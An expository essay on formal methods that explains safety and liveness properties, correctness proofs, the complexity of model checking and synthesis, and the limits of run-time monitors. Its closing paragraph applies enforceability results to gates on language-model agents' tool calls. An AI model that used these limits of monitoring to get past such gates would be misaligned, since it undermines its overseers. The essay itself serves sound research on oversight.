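# Safety properties and full correctness specifications in formal methods, and what the distinction shows for learned systems

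## What safety, liveness and correctness mean

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a computer program should do, which is called its specification, and for proving that the program does it. Engineers can try to specify everything they want from a program, or only a few things it must never do, such as overwriting another program's memory. Specifying only the prohibitions seems much easier. The hope that it is easier has spread from software verification to systems that learn their behavior from data, since nobody knows how to write a complete specification for many of them. Whether the hope is justified depends partly on what people mean by "safety", "correctness" and "easier". Formal methods provide exact definitions of safety and correctness.

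The terms "safety" and "liveness" go back to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who worked on programs in which several processes run at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. As Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program can stop only with a right result, and how to prove that it does stop. Lamport generalized these two ideas because few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop. His notions stayed informal until 1984 and 1985, when he and then others made them rigorous.

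### Traces and properties

A state is a snapshot of a program: the value of every variable, together with the place that the program has reached in its code. A trace is the sequence of states that one run produces. Take a routine that sorts an array of numbers into ascending order by swapping neighbors. On the input 3, 1, 2 the array might go through these contents:

[3, 1, 2] → [1, 3, 2] → [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3] → …

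Each state also records the index the routine is reading and whether the routine has finished. The repetition at the end follows a convention used in Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985), in which every trace is infinite and a run that ends repeats its last state forever.

A property is a set of traces, and a program has the property if all of its traces are in the set. Any set of traces counts, even if it isn't useful as a specification. For example, "the array is in ascending order at every tenth step" is a property because it defines a set of traces.

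A program has a property only if all of its runs satisfy it, so one bad run in a million is enough for the program to lack the property. In *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, Lamport (2025) concedes that he would be happy with a program that did the right thing 99.99% of the time, and that extensive testing can ensure this for many programs. He uses the stricter standard because concurrent processes can take their steps in an enormous number of different orders. Testing reaches a tiny fraction of these orders, and a small change in the hardware can bring out faulty runs that had never occurred in years of use.

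Some reasonable requirements are not properties in this sense. Wayne's *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives the example of the requirement that a die could come up six. No single trace can violate it, because a trace without a six doesn't show that a six was impossible.

### The definition of safety

Write S^ω for the set of all infinite sequences of states and S* for the set of all finite ones. For a trace σ, let σᵢ be its first i states, and let σᵢβ be those states followed by some other infinite sequence β. Alpern and Schneider's definition is then that a property P is a safety property if

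∀σ ∈ S^ω : σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ≥ 0 : ∀β ∈ S^ω : σᵢβ ∉ P

If a trace violates a safety property, then after finitely many steps no continuation can make the trace satisfy it.

"The routine never reads outside the array" is a safety property. If the array has n cells, numbered from 0 to n − 1, the bad thing is a state in which the routine reads at an index below 0 or above n − 1. A trace that reaches such a state violates the property, whatever the routine does afterwards.

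Alpern and Schneider stress that the "bad thing" only has to happen at an identifiable point. It need not harm anyone or be visible in a single state. Wayne gives the example of a traffic light that must not go straight from green to red, where the violation is a pair of states. Another of Wayne's examples is the rule that each client receives every message at most once, which two states twenty steps apart can violate. For the sorting routine, "the array never changes except by a swap of two neighbors" is a rule about pairs of consecutive states.

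### The definition of liveness

A property P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ S* : ∃β ∈ S^ω : αβ ∈ P

However a trace begins, some continuation of it will satisfy a given liveness property. The standard example is "the routine ends." If the routine has made a million swaps on an array of three numbers, an observer may strongly suspect that it will never end, but the next state could be marked "finished," so the trace so far does not yet violate the property.

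The continuation β can be any sequence of states, including one that the routine could never produce. Someone who reads the code may see at once that it loops forever. But as Lamport explains in *Liveness*, a chapter of an online tutorial, someone who only watches the states, without knowing which algorithm produces them, would have to see the whole infinite run to be sure. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) also describe the contrast in terms of observation in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, where a finite stretch of a trace can always reveal the violation of a safety property but never that of a liveness property.

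The two definitions are asymmetric because a bad thing happens at a particular moment, while a good thing may be spread over the entire trace, as when a process must make progress infinitely often. Alpern and Schneider acknowledged that nobody could prove their definitions right, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined. They defended the definitions with examples and the simplicity of the resulting mathematics.

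### Partial and full correctness

A program is partially correct if, whenever it ends, its result meets the specification. For the sorting routine this means: if it ends, the output is a sorted rearrangement of the input. With A for the array at the start and B for the array at the end, the requirement on the output has two clauses:

- B[k] ≤ B[k+1] for every k from 0 to n − 2
- every value occurs exactly as often in B as in A

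If a sorting specification doesn't require each value to occur as often in the output as in the input, a routine could meet it by filling the array with zeros.

Full correctness means the program ends and its result meets a complete specification of what it should do. For the sorting routine, this means that the routine must end as well as satisfy the two clauses.

Partial correctness reads like a description of good behavior, yet it is a safety property, and Lamport already gave it as his example of one in 1977. The bad thing is a state that carries the "finished" mark while B breaks one of the clauses. Once a trace contains such a state, no continuation can take it out again. "It ends" is a liveness property. Full correctness combines the two and belongs to neither class. A trace that finishes with a disordered array has gone irreparably wrong after finitely many steps, which cannot happen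 with a liveness property; a trace that runs on forever violates full correctness without there being any such step, which cannot happen with a safety property. (Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.)

The distinction between safety and full correctness differs from the distinction between safety and liveness, as the sorting routine shows. In its specification, the requirements on the array's order and contents are all safety properties, and the only liveness property is that the routine terminates.

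Larger specifications have much the same structure. Lamport writes an algorithm as a single formula with one part for the permitted initial states, one for the permitted steps and one for liveness. In his experience, the steps part can run to hundreds of lines, while the liveness part is at most a few. Lamport (2019) notes in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* that the first two parts together always form a safety property. A step-by-step description of everything an algorithm may do is therefore a safety property, however long it is.

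Termination is a liveness property, but it becomes a safety property once it has a deadline. Lamport points out that finishing within a billion years is a safety property, because an observer who has watched for that long knows whether the program finished. The same is true of a sorting routine finishing within n² steps. Henzinger's *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (1992) attributes the change to the fact that time advances whether or not the program does anything, and finds that a response within a fixed time has many of the characteristics of safety. Designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound", even when they could not name the bound, according to *From Liveness to Promptness*, which presents a logic for expressing such bounds.

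With a deadline of n² steps, the sorting routine's complete specification is a single safety property: the routine never finishes with a wrong output and never runs past the deadline. The same formula can therefore be both a safety property and a complete specification, so the slogan that safety is easier than correctness cannot be a claim about the formal classes. It can sensibly compare a narrow prohibition, such as the rule about reading outside the array, with a complete specification that is itself mostly or wholly a safety property but requires much more.

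### The program that does nothing

A program that does nothing useful can satisfy a narrow prohibition, but not a complete specification. For example, a sorting routine that halts before reading anything never reads outside the array. A routine that loops forever without touching the array also obeys this prohibition, and it is partially correct as well, because it never finishes with a wrong output.

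Lamport observes that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. This follows from his definition of safety, which considers only properties for which it makes no difference how often a state repeats. A trace satisfies a safety property exactly when each of its finite beginnings does, where a finite beginning counts as a run that halts at its last state. A safety property that permits a run therefore also permits the program to stop at any point in that run, so it cannot require the program to take a step.

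In the mutual exclusion problem, two processes must never be in their critical sections at the same time, for instance because both would print on the same printer. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section meets this requirement trivially. The documentation of P, a language for modeling and checking distributed systems, describes a bank server that must give the correct balance in every reply. A model of the server that drops all requests and never replies passes this check. The documentation therefore tells users to always specify safety and liveness together.

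Lamport also warns that a mistake in writing the mathematical model may exclude the runs in which the program would have failed, so a checking tool will find no violation. A good way to catch the mistake is to have the tool check that something useful eventually happens.

A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, but not all. An idle sorting routine violates the requirement that it finish within n² steps. An idle autopilot violates the requirement that the aircraft never descend below 100 meters, because the aircraft keeps moving. In Lamport's halted run, the environment stops along with the program, but a real program's inactivity doesn't stop its environment. When the environment changes by itself, doing nothing is no longer a trivial way to satisfy a safety property, and the program may have to do a good deal to satisfy it.

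A system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Wayne says that most of the properties people want from a system are safety properties, but that without some liveness properties there would be no reason to have the system. Measuring how rarely a system breaks its rules therefore means little without also measuring how much of its work it still completes.

### Easier to state, to prove or to enforce

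A requirement can be easy to write but hard to check, or the reverse, and keeping a running program within it is a separate problem. Practitioners often treat these as a single advantage of prohibitions. In *The importance of liveness properties (with TLA+ Part 1)*, Vanlightly (2023) draws on years of experience with TLA+, Lamport's specification language. He says invariants, which are conditions that hold in every state of every run, get attention partly because they are easy to write and check.

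A requirement is easier to state if it takes less text and its author is less likely to leave something out. The rule against reading outside an array is 0 ≤ i < n, where i is the index and n is the array's length. The full specification of sorting is only a little longer, because sorting happens to have a short complete description. The gap should be far wider for an operating system, and "a helpful answer to a customer" has no complete description to compare with. It is unclear whether useful prohibitions stay short, since "never insult a customer", unlike the array rule, doesn't refer to anything a program stores. It is also unclear whether a list of prohibitions covering everything people fear would be any shorter than the complete specification it was meant to avoid.

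Proving a requirement means showing that every trace of the program is in the set of traces the requirement allows. If a complete specification includes a prohibition, any proof of the specification also proves the prohibition, so proving the prohibition alone never takes more work. It may not take much less. For example, some sorting routines count their input values by using each value as an index into a table. Proving that such a routine never reads outside the table requires establishing how large the values can be, which is a fact about the data and not only about the loop. Whether a requirement is a safety property is also not a reliable guide to how hard it is to prove. Lamport remarks that it is easier to prove that a program eventually ends than to prove that it ends within a given time, although the version with the time limit is the safety property. The open question is how much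 of the work of a full proof is already needed to prove the prohibition.

Engineers can enforce a requirement without a proof about the program by attaching a monitor, a mechanism that watches the running system step by step and may stop or change its actions. For the array rule, the monitor makes a comparison before each read. For partial correctness, it can inspect the finished array and withhold it if the order or the contents are wrong. A deadline is harder to enforce because the monitor can detect that n² steps have passed, but stopping the routine then does not produce a sorted array. Whether a prohibition is easier to enforce than a complete specification therefore depends on what the monitor can observe, what it can substitute for an action it blocks, and how much useful work the system still does while monitored.

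## What theorems say about proving each kind of property

A complete specification usually combines prohibitions with requirements that something happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two parts can always be separated. This is useful because they require different kinds of proof.

### Splitting a property in two

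Take any property P. Its safety part, written cl(P) for "closure", contains every trace that never loses its chance of satisfying P:

cl(P) = {σ ∈ S^ω : ∀i ≥ 0 : ∃β ∈ S^ω : σᵢβ ∈ P}

Every trace in P is also in cl(P), since the rest of the trace continues each of its beginnings. The set cl(P) is a safety property because if a trace lies outside it, some beginning of that trace has no continuation in P, so every trace with that beginning lies outside cl(P). It is also the smallest safety property that contains P. If Q is any safety property that contains P and a trace violates Q, then some beginning of the trace has no continuation in Q, and therefore none in P, so the trace lies outside cl(P).

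The liveness part L consists of P together with everything outside cl(P):

L = P ∪ (S^ω ∖ cl(P))

L is a liveness property because every finite beginning α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all of its continuations lie outside cl(P), so they are in L. The intersection of cl(P) and L is P, because L adds to P only traces outside cl(P).

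Alpern and Schneider illustrate the theorem with the requirement that an event of type E2 eventually happens and that only events of type E1 come before it. For example, an elevator must eventually arrive, and its doors must stay shut until then. The safety part is that the doors never open before the elevator arrives. It permits a trace in which the elevator hangs in the shaft forever with its doors shut, since the elevator could still arrive after any finite part of that trace. Alpern and Schneider's liveness part is that E2 eventually happens, which here means that the elevator eventually arrives. The construction in the proof gives a weaker liveness part, that the elevator arrives or the doors open at some point. Combining either version with the safety part gives the original requirement, so the liveness part isn't unique.

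Alpern and Schneider used topology in their proof, treating safety properties as closed sets and liveness properties as dense sets. Manolios and Trefler (2003) showed in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* that much weaker assumptions about the closure suffice, so the theorem covers requirements on both single traces and branching trees of possible runs.

### Why the split proves less than it seems to

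A companion theorem in the same 1985 paper is that any property is also the intersection of two liveness properties, provided that there are at least two different states. Call the states a and b. Let Lₐ be the set of traces that from some point on repeat a forever, and L_b the same for b. Both are liveness properties, because any finite beginning can continue with an endless run of a's or b's, and no trace belongs to both. Therefore

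(P ∪ Lₐ) ∩ (P ∪ L_b) = P

and both sets on the left are liveness properties, since adding traces to a liveness property leaves it one.

This splits the rule that a sorting routine never reads outside its array into two odd requirements. One is "it never reads outside the array, or it ends up stuck in state a", and the other is the same with state b. Each formally counts as a liveness property, and together they are equivalent to the array rule, but the array rule still doesn't require anything good to happen. Similarly, the first theorem's split into safety and liveness parts doesn't show that a specification's liveness part is substantial, or that its safety part is small and easy. If the sorting specification includes a deadline, its safety part is the whole specification, and its liveness part is the set of all traces, which requires nothing.

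A list of safety properties always amounts to another safety property, but a list of liveness properties may not amount to a liveness property. It may even be contradictory, as Lₐ and L_b are in the proof of the companion theorem. The computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, whose topological view of safety and liveness Alpern and Schneider used, was unhappy with their definition of liveness for this reason.

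### Invariants and decreasing quantities

The usual way to prove a safety property is to find an invariant, a condition on single states that holds at the start and every step preserves. If the invariant also rules out the bad thing, the bad thing never happens. A proof of liveness also needs a quantity that every step reduces until the good thing has happened and that cannot fall forever, such as a whole number that never drops below zero.

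A simple routine can sort an array B of n numbers by swapping neighbors. It uses an index i, which starts at 1. As long as i < n, it repeats the following step:

- if i = 0 or B[i−1] ≤ B[i], add 1 to i
- otherwise, swap B[i−1] and B[i], and subtract 1 from i

The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n is enough to prove that the routine never reads outside the array. It holds at the start if the array isn't empty. The routine adds 1 to i only when i < n and subtracts 1 only when i > 0, so each step preserves the invariant. The routine reads B[i−1] and B[i] only when i is between 1 and n − 1, so both cells exist.

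Partial correctness is also a safety property, but proving it takes a stronger invariant. One that works is "the first i entries are in order, and B is a rearrangement of the input". The first i entries stay in order because the routine raises i only after checking that the next entry fits, and when it lowers i, the swap touches only entries outside the shortened stretch. The more obvious condition, "if i = n, the array is in order", is too weak. A state with i = n − 1 and a disordered array satisfies it, but the next step may raise i to n with the array still disordered. Most of the thought in such a proof goes into finding a condition strong enough that every step preserves it.

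To prove that the routine terminates, call a pair of entries inverted if the larger comes first, and let v be twice the number of inverted pairs plus n − i. Moving forward raises i by 1, so v falls by 1. A swap removes exactly one inverted pair and lowers i by 1, so v changes by −2 + 1 and again falls by 1. The invariant from the array rule ensures that i never exceeds n, so v can't become negative and the routine must end. On the input 3, 1, 2, which has two inverted pairs, v starts at 6 and the routine takes six steps.

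The same number also gives a deadline. An array of n numbers has at most n(n − 1)/2 inverted pairs, so v starts at no more than n² − 1, and the routine finishes within n² steps, including a possible extra step to set the "finished" mark. A proof of termination doesn't always yield a usable deadline, because a decreasing quantity may start at a value that nobody can bound in advance.

Alpern and Schneider (1987) formalize this practical experience as a theorem in *Recognizing safety and liveness*. They describe properties with Büchi automata, finite machines that read an infinite trace and accept it if the run visits certain marked states infinitely often. They use a deterministic automaton, which has only one possible run on each trace, to derive six conditions that a program must meet to have the property. Four of the conditions amount to an invariance argument, and two require a decreasing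 quantity. For a safety property, the two conditions on the decreasing quantity hold trivially, so an invariant suffices. For a liveness property, those two conditions remain, along with two of the invariance conditions.

A liveness proof therefore has an extra component, but the theorem doesn't imply that invariants are easy to find.

### Checking liveness by checking safety

If a system has a finite number N of states, "p eventually happens" holds for it exactly when "p happens within N steps" does, and the version with the deadline is a safety property. This is because a run of N steps without p must visit some state twice, and the system can then repeat the loop between the two visits forever without p happening. In practice N is far too large for this to be useful, since a hundred on/off variables already give 2¹⁰⁰ states.

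*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) presents a translation that avoids counting to N. The translation adds two things to the model: a memory that can save a copy of the current state once, at any moment, and a flag that records whether p has happened so far. The new safety property is that the flag is set whenever the system returns to the saved state. The checking tool tries every moment for saving, so it will find a loop without p if one exists.

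One of their examples is a counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 and never reaches its fifth possible value, −1. The liveness property is that the counter eventually reaches −1. If the memory saves the initial 0, the counter returns to 0 four steps later with the flag still unset. This violates the safety property, and the finite trace up to that point describes the infinite run that violates the liveness property.

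The translation turns |S| states into 2·|S|·(|S| + 1), so the five states of the counter become 60. Biere and colleagues measured the slowdown on a protocol of the FireWire data bus, in which connected devices must eventually elect a leader. On the correct protocol, the safety version took between 3.5 and 6 times as long as the ordinary liveness check. On a faulty version, it took between 1.6 and 3.1 times as long but always found a shortest counterexample. The translation was attractive because many industrial tools could check only safety. It also handles fairness assumptions, for instance that each process keeps getting its turn, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of assumptions.

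Some recent liveness checkers, including the one Xia, Cimatti and colleagues present in *Avoiding the Shoals*, still work by running a sequence of safety checks.

The reduction depends on states repeating, so it can fail for systems with infinitely many states. Manolios and Trefler point to infinite-state systems for which an algorithm can determine whether a safety property can be violated but not whether a fair run exists. For programs with unlimited memory, no algorithm can check even safety properties in general. "The program never finishes" is a safety property, because a trace that reaches the "finished" mark has permanently violated it. An algorithm that could check this property for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

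### The cost of model checking

Model checking is the automatic search of a model, usually a finite one, for traces that violate a formula. The formula is often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The general method builds a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the violating traces, then searches for a cycle that the model and the automaton can repeat together forever. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

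The search can be simpler for safety properties. Kupferman and Vardi explain in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001) that a tool only has to look for a bad prefix, a finite beginning of an execution that violates the property however the execution continues. The tool can look for one by exploring the reachable states. It doesn't have to search for cycles, which is often infeasible on large models.

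The number of states in an automaton that recognizes every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A variant of one of Kupferman and Vardi's examples shows where the size comes from. Traces consist of the numbers 1 to n and the symbol &, and the symbol right after the first & must be a number that hasn't occurred before. If all n numbers have already occurred, a violation is certain as soon as the first & appears, one symbol before it happens. To detect this at once, an automaton must keep track of which of the 2ⁿ possible sets of numbers has occurred. If it can detect the violation one symbol later, about n states are enough, provided that the automaton may have several possible runs and accepts when any of them does.

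A model checker must detect every violation, but it does not have to do so at the earliest possible point. Kupferman and Vardi show that for the safety formulas people naturally write, an automaton that detects every violation eventually is no harder to build than the ordinary one. Restricting attention to safety therefore simplifies the search and leaves the automaton about the same size.

### The cost of synthesis

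A synthesis tool starts from the formula and constructs a program that satisfies it. The program controls some variables and its environment controls the others, so the task resembles a game in which the program must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) gives two small formulas as examples. The first requires the program's output to always equal the previous input, which the program can achieve by copying. The second requires the output to always equal the next input. Some traces satisfy this formula, but no program can guarantee it, because it would have to predict what the environment will do.

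*On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) shows that synthesis from LTL takes, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, attributes one exponential to translating the formula into a Büchi automaton and the other to making that automaton deterministic. Determinism matters because the program must act before it sees future inputs, and the right run of a nondeterministic automaton can depend on those inputs.

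Both exponentials arise while the tool is building the game. Once the game is an explicit list of positions and moves, solving it for a safety property takes time proportional to its size. For full LTL, the classical construction ends in a kind of game that is NP-complete to solve. Safety therefore has an advantage at this stage, although the game itself may still be enormous.

Restricting LTL to safety formulas can make the game smaller, depending on how the formulas are written. A formula about the past has a definite truth value at each moment, so a deterministic automaton only needs to store the current truth values of the formula's parts. According to *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024), this automaton takes singly exponential time to build, and synthesis from such formulas is EXPTIME-complete, one exponential below full LTL. Every safety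 property expressible in LTL can be written as "always φ", where φ is a condition on the past, but rewriting a formula this way may make it longer and cancel the saving.

Safety formulas about the future are usually written in Safety LTL, which is LTL without "until". Arteche and Hermo claim that synthesis from this fragment is also only singly exponential, contrary to an earlier conjecture that it is as hard as for full LTL. The claim is unconfirmed, and there is reason for caution because their argument depends on rewriting each formula into a much simpler one, possibly with extra variables, that a program can satisfy exactly when it can satisfy the original. If the program has to set an extra variable before it sees the input that determines the right value, it may be unable to satisfy the new formula even though it could have satisfied the original. Singly exponential bounds do hold for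 several narrower safety fragments, including formulas whose only temporal operators are "always" and "next".

Liveness doesn't necessarily make synthesis slow either. The fragment GR(1) (generalized reactivity of rank 1) permits certain liveness requirements. *A Tableau Method for the Realizability and Synthesis of Reactive Safety Specifications* (2022) describes the GR(1) synthesis algorithm as polynomial, whereas Arteche and Hermo list the same problem as exponential. The two descriptions are consistent because the time is polynomial in the number of positions in the game, and a specification with n true-or-false variables can produce a game with 2ⁿ positions.

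### From worst cases to practice

A worst-case bound describes the hardest formulas of each length, which people may never write. Kupferman and Vardi expect the safety formulas their method fails on to be rare, because they are needlessly complicated. Arteche and Hermo report that an algorithm for Safety LTL with a doubly exponential bound has run reasonably fast in practice. But the bounds have influenced what researchers attempted. *Reactive synthesis* tools developed much later than model-checking tools, and *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) gives the doubly exponential result as one reason.

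A mild bound can be just as misleading, because a check may still need too much time or memory. The FireWire model had at most four devices. With four devices of three ports each, neither the liveness check nor its safety translation finished within an hour and a gigabyte of memory on a 2002 computer. The formula was short, but the model had too many states.

All these bounds also assume that someone has already written the formula and the model. They measure a machine's time and memory, not the work of deciding what to require or of finding an invariant by hand. Kupferman and Vardi note that proofs based on invariants are less sensitive to the number of states than model checking is, but need a lot of help from the user.

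The bounds also don't compare the effort of proving a narrow prohibition with that of proving a complete specification. For the sorting routine, proving the array rule requires showing that "0 ≤ i ≤ n", while proving partial correctness requires showing that "the first i entries are in order, and B is a rearrangement of the input". For a real operating system or compiler, the difference in effort depends on the program, and complexity classes don't measure it.

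## What theorems say a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor doesn't need a proof about the program it watches, but it observes only a single trace, and only the part that has already happened. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out what this implies for monitors that can respond to a violation only by halting the program just before it occurs.

### Why halting enforces only safety properties

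Firewalls and operating system access checks are halting monitors. Compilers and theorem provers aren't, because they analyze a program's text, which provides information about runs that haven't taken place. In this literature, traces usually consist of actions, such as sending a message, and a run that stops is a finite trace.

Schneider starts from a very broad notion of a security policy: any condition on the set of all traces that a program can produce. Write P̂(σ) for "trace σ passes the monitor's test". The way the monitor works restricts the policies it can enforce in three ways:

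- It has only one trace to judge. A program must therefore satisfy the policy exactly when each of its traces passes P̂ on its own.
- It cannot rely on the future. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let an unacceptable finite trace τ through in the hope that later steps will put it right. If τ fails P̂, then τ followed by any continuation must fail too.
- It must reject a trace after finitely many steps. If σ fails P̂, then some finite beginning of σ must already fail.

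Together these conditions define safety. If a trace violates the policy, then by the third condition some finite beginning of the trace already violates it, and by the second condition no continuation of that beginning is acceptable. A monitor that can only halt the program can therefore enforce only safety properties. Rushby had reached the same conclusion informally in 1989 for the kernels of secure operating systems.

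Schneider describes enforceable rules with security automata. The monitor tracks the automaton's current state and halts the program if the automaton has no transition for the program's next step. His first example is the rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read", and a FileRead moves it to "file read". In that state, Send has no transition, and every other step leaves the state unchanged. The following table shows the automaton's run on two traces.

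| Step | Permitted trace | State afterwards | Forbidden trace | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send | no file read | Send | no file read |
| 2 | FileRead | file read | FileRead | file read |
| 3 | Compute | file read | Compute | file read |
| 4 | FileRead | file read | Send | none: the monitor halts the program |

The monitor intervenes before the fourth step of the forbidden trace, so the second message never goes out. It stores only one of two values. The automaton's size depends on the rule and not on the program, which is the main attraction of enforcement compared with proof.

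Enforcement still requires some knowledge of the program. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the monitor's definition of Send must include them all. The program must also be unable to overwrite the monitor's memory. The monitor's overhead depends on how often it must check. A rule about files needs a check only when the program calls the operating system, but a rule about every change in the program's state needs one at every instruction.

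Another of Schneider's automata allows a service provider, once a customer has paid, only to serve that customer. A halting monitor can block any other action, but the provider can still keep the money and do nothing. "Payment guarantees service" is not a safety property, because after any finite wait the service could still come.

### Actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent

Schneider proved that every rule a halting monitor can enforce is a safety property, but such a monitor can't enforce every safety property. His counterexample is the rule that no user may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. Like other deadlines, this is a safety property, but the monitor can't prevent a violation by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, halting the program enforces it because no further steps occur, though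 the user still doesn't get the resource.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into a general theory. They divide a system's actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by halting the system, and ones that it can only observe. Clock ticks belong to the second group, and so do failures, since otherwise a monitor could simply forbid the system to fail. They compare two rules:

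- after a failure, nobody may log in for at least 3 time units
- a delivery must follow every request within 3 time units, unless the system stops in the meantime

Both rules are safety properties by the usual definition, but only the first is enforceable. When the monitor observes a failure, it counts ticks and blocks any login that comes too early. Under the second rule, a request followed by three ticks is still acceptable, because the delivery could come next. If a fourth tick comes instead, the trace breaks the rule, and the monitor can't prevent a tick. It also couldn't have refused the request, because that would have blocked a run that might have complied.

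Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every trace that violates the rule must have a finite beginning that no continuation can make compliant, and that beginning must not end in an action the monitor can only observe. Second, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one. Third, a system that has done nothing yet must comply with the rule.

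Whether a rule is enforceable depends on the system as well as the rule. In one example, a system must undo its earlier actions in reverse order after a failure before it continues. A monitor can enforce this if it can block every action, but not if it can only observe failures, not block them, because a second failure may occur before the undoing is finished. An algorithm can check whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is given as a finite automaton or an LTL formula. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, like LTL model checking. Adding time limits to the formulas makes the problem harder, and no algorithm exists for automata with an unbounded stack.

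Later work makes finer distinctions. Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) arranges actions by how much control the monitor has over them. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels each event by whether the monitor can observe, suppress or cause it. A monitor that could cause a delivery by itself could meet the deadline in the second rule.

A monitor can't halt the aircraft that must stay above 100 meters. It has to act while there is still time to recover, so its design must account for how the aircraft moves as well as for the rule.

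### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that halts every program at once never lets a violation through, so preventing violations can't be the only requirement. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, treat a monitor as something that turns the sequence of actions a program attempts into the sequence that actually takes effect. Let σ be the attempted sequence and τ the resulting one. The monitor is

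- sound if P̂(τ) holds for every σ
- transparent if τ = σ whenever P̂(σ) holds.

The definition of transparency can also allow τ to differ from σ as long as the two are equivalent for the system's purposes. Soundness protects everyone else from the program, and transparency keeps the monitor from disrupting a program that obeys the rule. If a program breaks the rule, the monitor may halt it or try to repair its behavior, but neither property requires the monitor to preserve any of the program's useful work.

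A halting monitor that can stop every action can soundly and transparently enforce exactly those safety properties that an algorithm can check on finite traces and that the empty trace satisfies. This is consistent with Schneider's counterexample, because Ligatti and colleagues assume that the monitor can stop every action, and no monitor can stop a clock.

### Holding actions back

Real monitors often do more than halt a program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) introduced edit automata, which can suppress an action without halting the program and insert actions that the program did not attempt.

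One of their examples is a market in which customers take apples and pay for them. In a simplified version, a customer's program has only the actions take(n) and pay(n), and the rule is that pay(n) must immediately follow every take(n), with no other payments. This isn't a safety property. A program that takes three apples and then stops has broken the rule, but at every point it could still have paid. (It isn't a liveness property either, because nothing can repair a trace that starts with taking three apples and paying for two.)

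A halting monitor fails on the very first action. If it lets take(3) through, the program may stop without paying. If it halts the program, it may have blocked an honest purchase. An edit automaton can postpone the decision:

| The program attempts | The monitor | Actions that have taken effect |
|---|---|---|
| take(3) | suppresses it and remembers it | none |
| pay(3) | inserts take(3) and lets pay(3) through | take(3), pay(3) |
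| take(2) | suppresses it and remembers it | take(3), pay(3) |
| nothing more | does nothing | take(3), pay(3) |

The paid purchase goes through unchanged, and the unpaid one never takes effect. Databases handle transactions similarly, recording changes provisionally and making them permanent only once the transaction is complete.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every "renewal property" that an algorithm can check on finite traces and that the empty trace satisfies. A renewal property is one for which every infinite trace σ meets the condition

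P̂(σ) ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ satisfy P̂

Each time the attempted sequence reaches an acceptable point, the monitor releases everything it has held back. A compliant infinite trace reaches such points infinitely often, so all of it eventually takes effect. A violating infinite trace has only finitely many such points, and the monitor withholds everything after the last one. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

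A monitor still can't enforce some other liveness requirements. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens. If it opens file 2 before closing file 1, file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever, it closes every file but always has one open. The monitor can never release any of the program's actions, so it blocks a compliant program completely. With a single file, the rule is enforceable because each opening and closing forms a transaction. Termination isn't a renewal property either, because an infinite run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run would have been acceptable as a complete run. Termination is the liveness part of the sorting specification, and even an edit automaton can't enforce it without sometimes cutting off a slow run that would have finished.

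The liveness requirements that an edit automaton does enforce are also weaker than they sound. In one example, a program must eventually perform an audit. The automaton only responds to actions the program attempts, and the program may attempt none, so the requirement has to allow doing nothing. The enforceable requirement is therefore that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. If the program never does, the monitor holds back all of its actions, and the system appears inactive from the outside.

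A monitor that holds an action back also has to let the program continue as if the action had happened, which is impossible if the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email. The monitor can't hold the email back until it has checked what the program does with the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Delaying an action can also change its effect if that effect depends on the time. Insertion has limits too, since a monitor can't sign a document for someone whose secret key it doesn't have.

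*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies these limits to language-model agents, which act by calling external tools. A gate checks each call before it takes effect, and many calls are irreversible. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must decide immediately can't enforce it, because it can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. Gates that must decide immediately can enforce only safety properties, even if they can replace a call with another action. Ray's proof assumes that a blocked call has no effect on the outside world, so it doesn't cover harm caused by delay.

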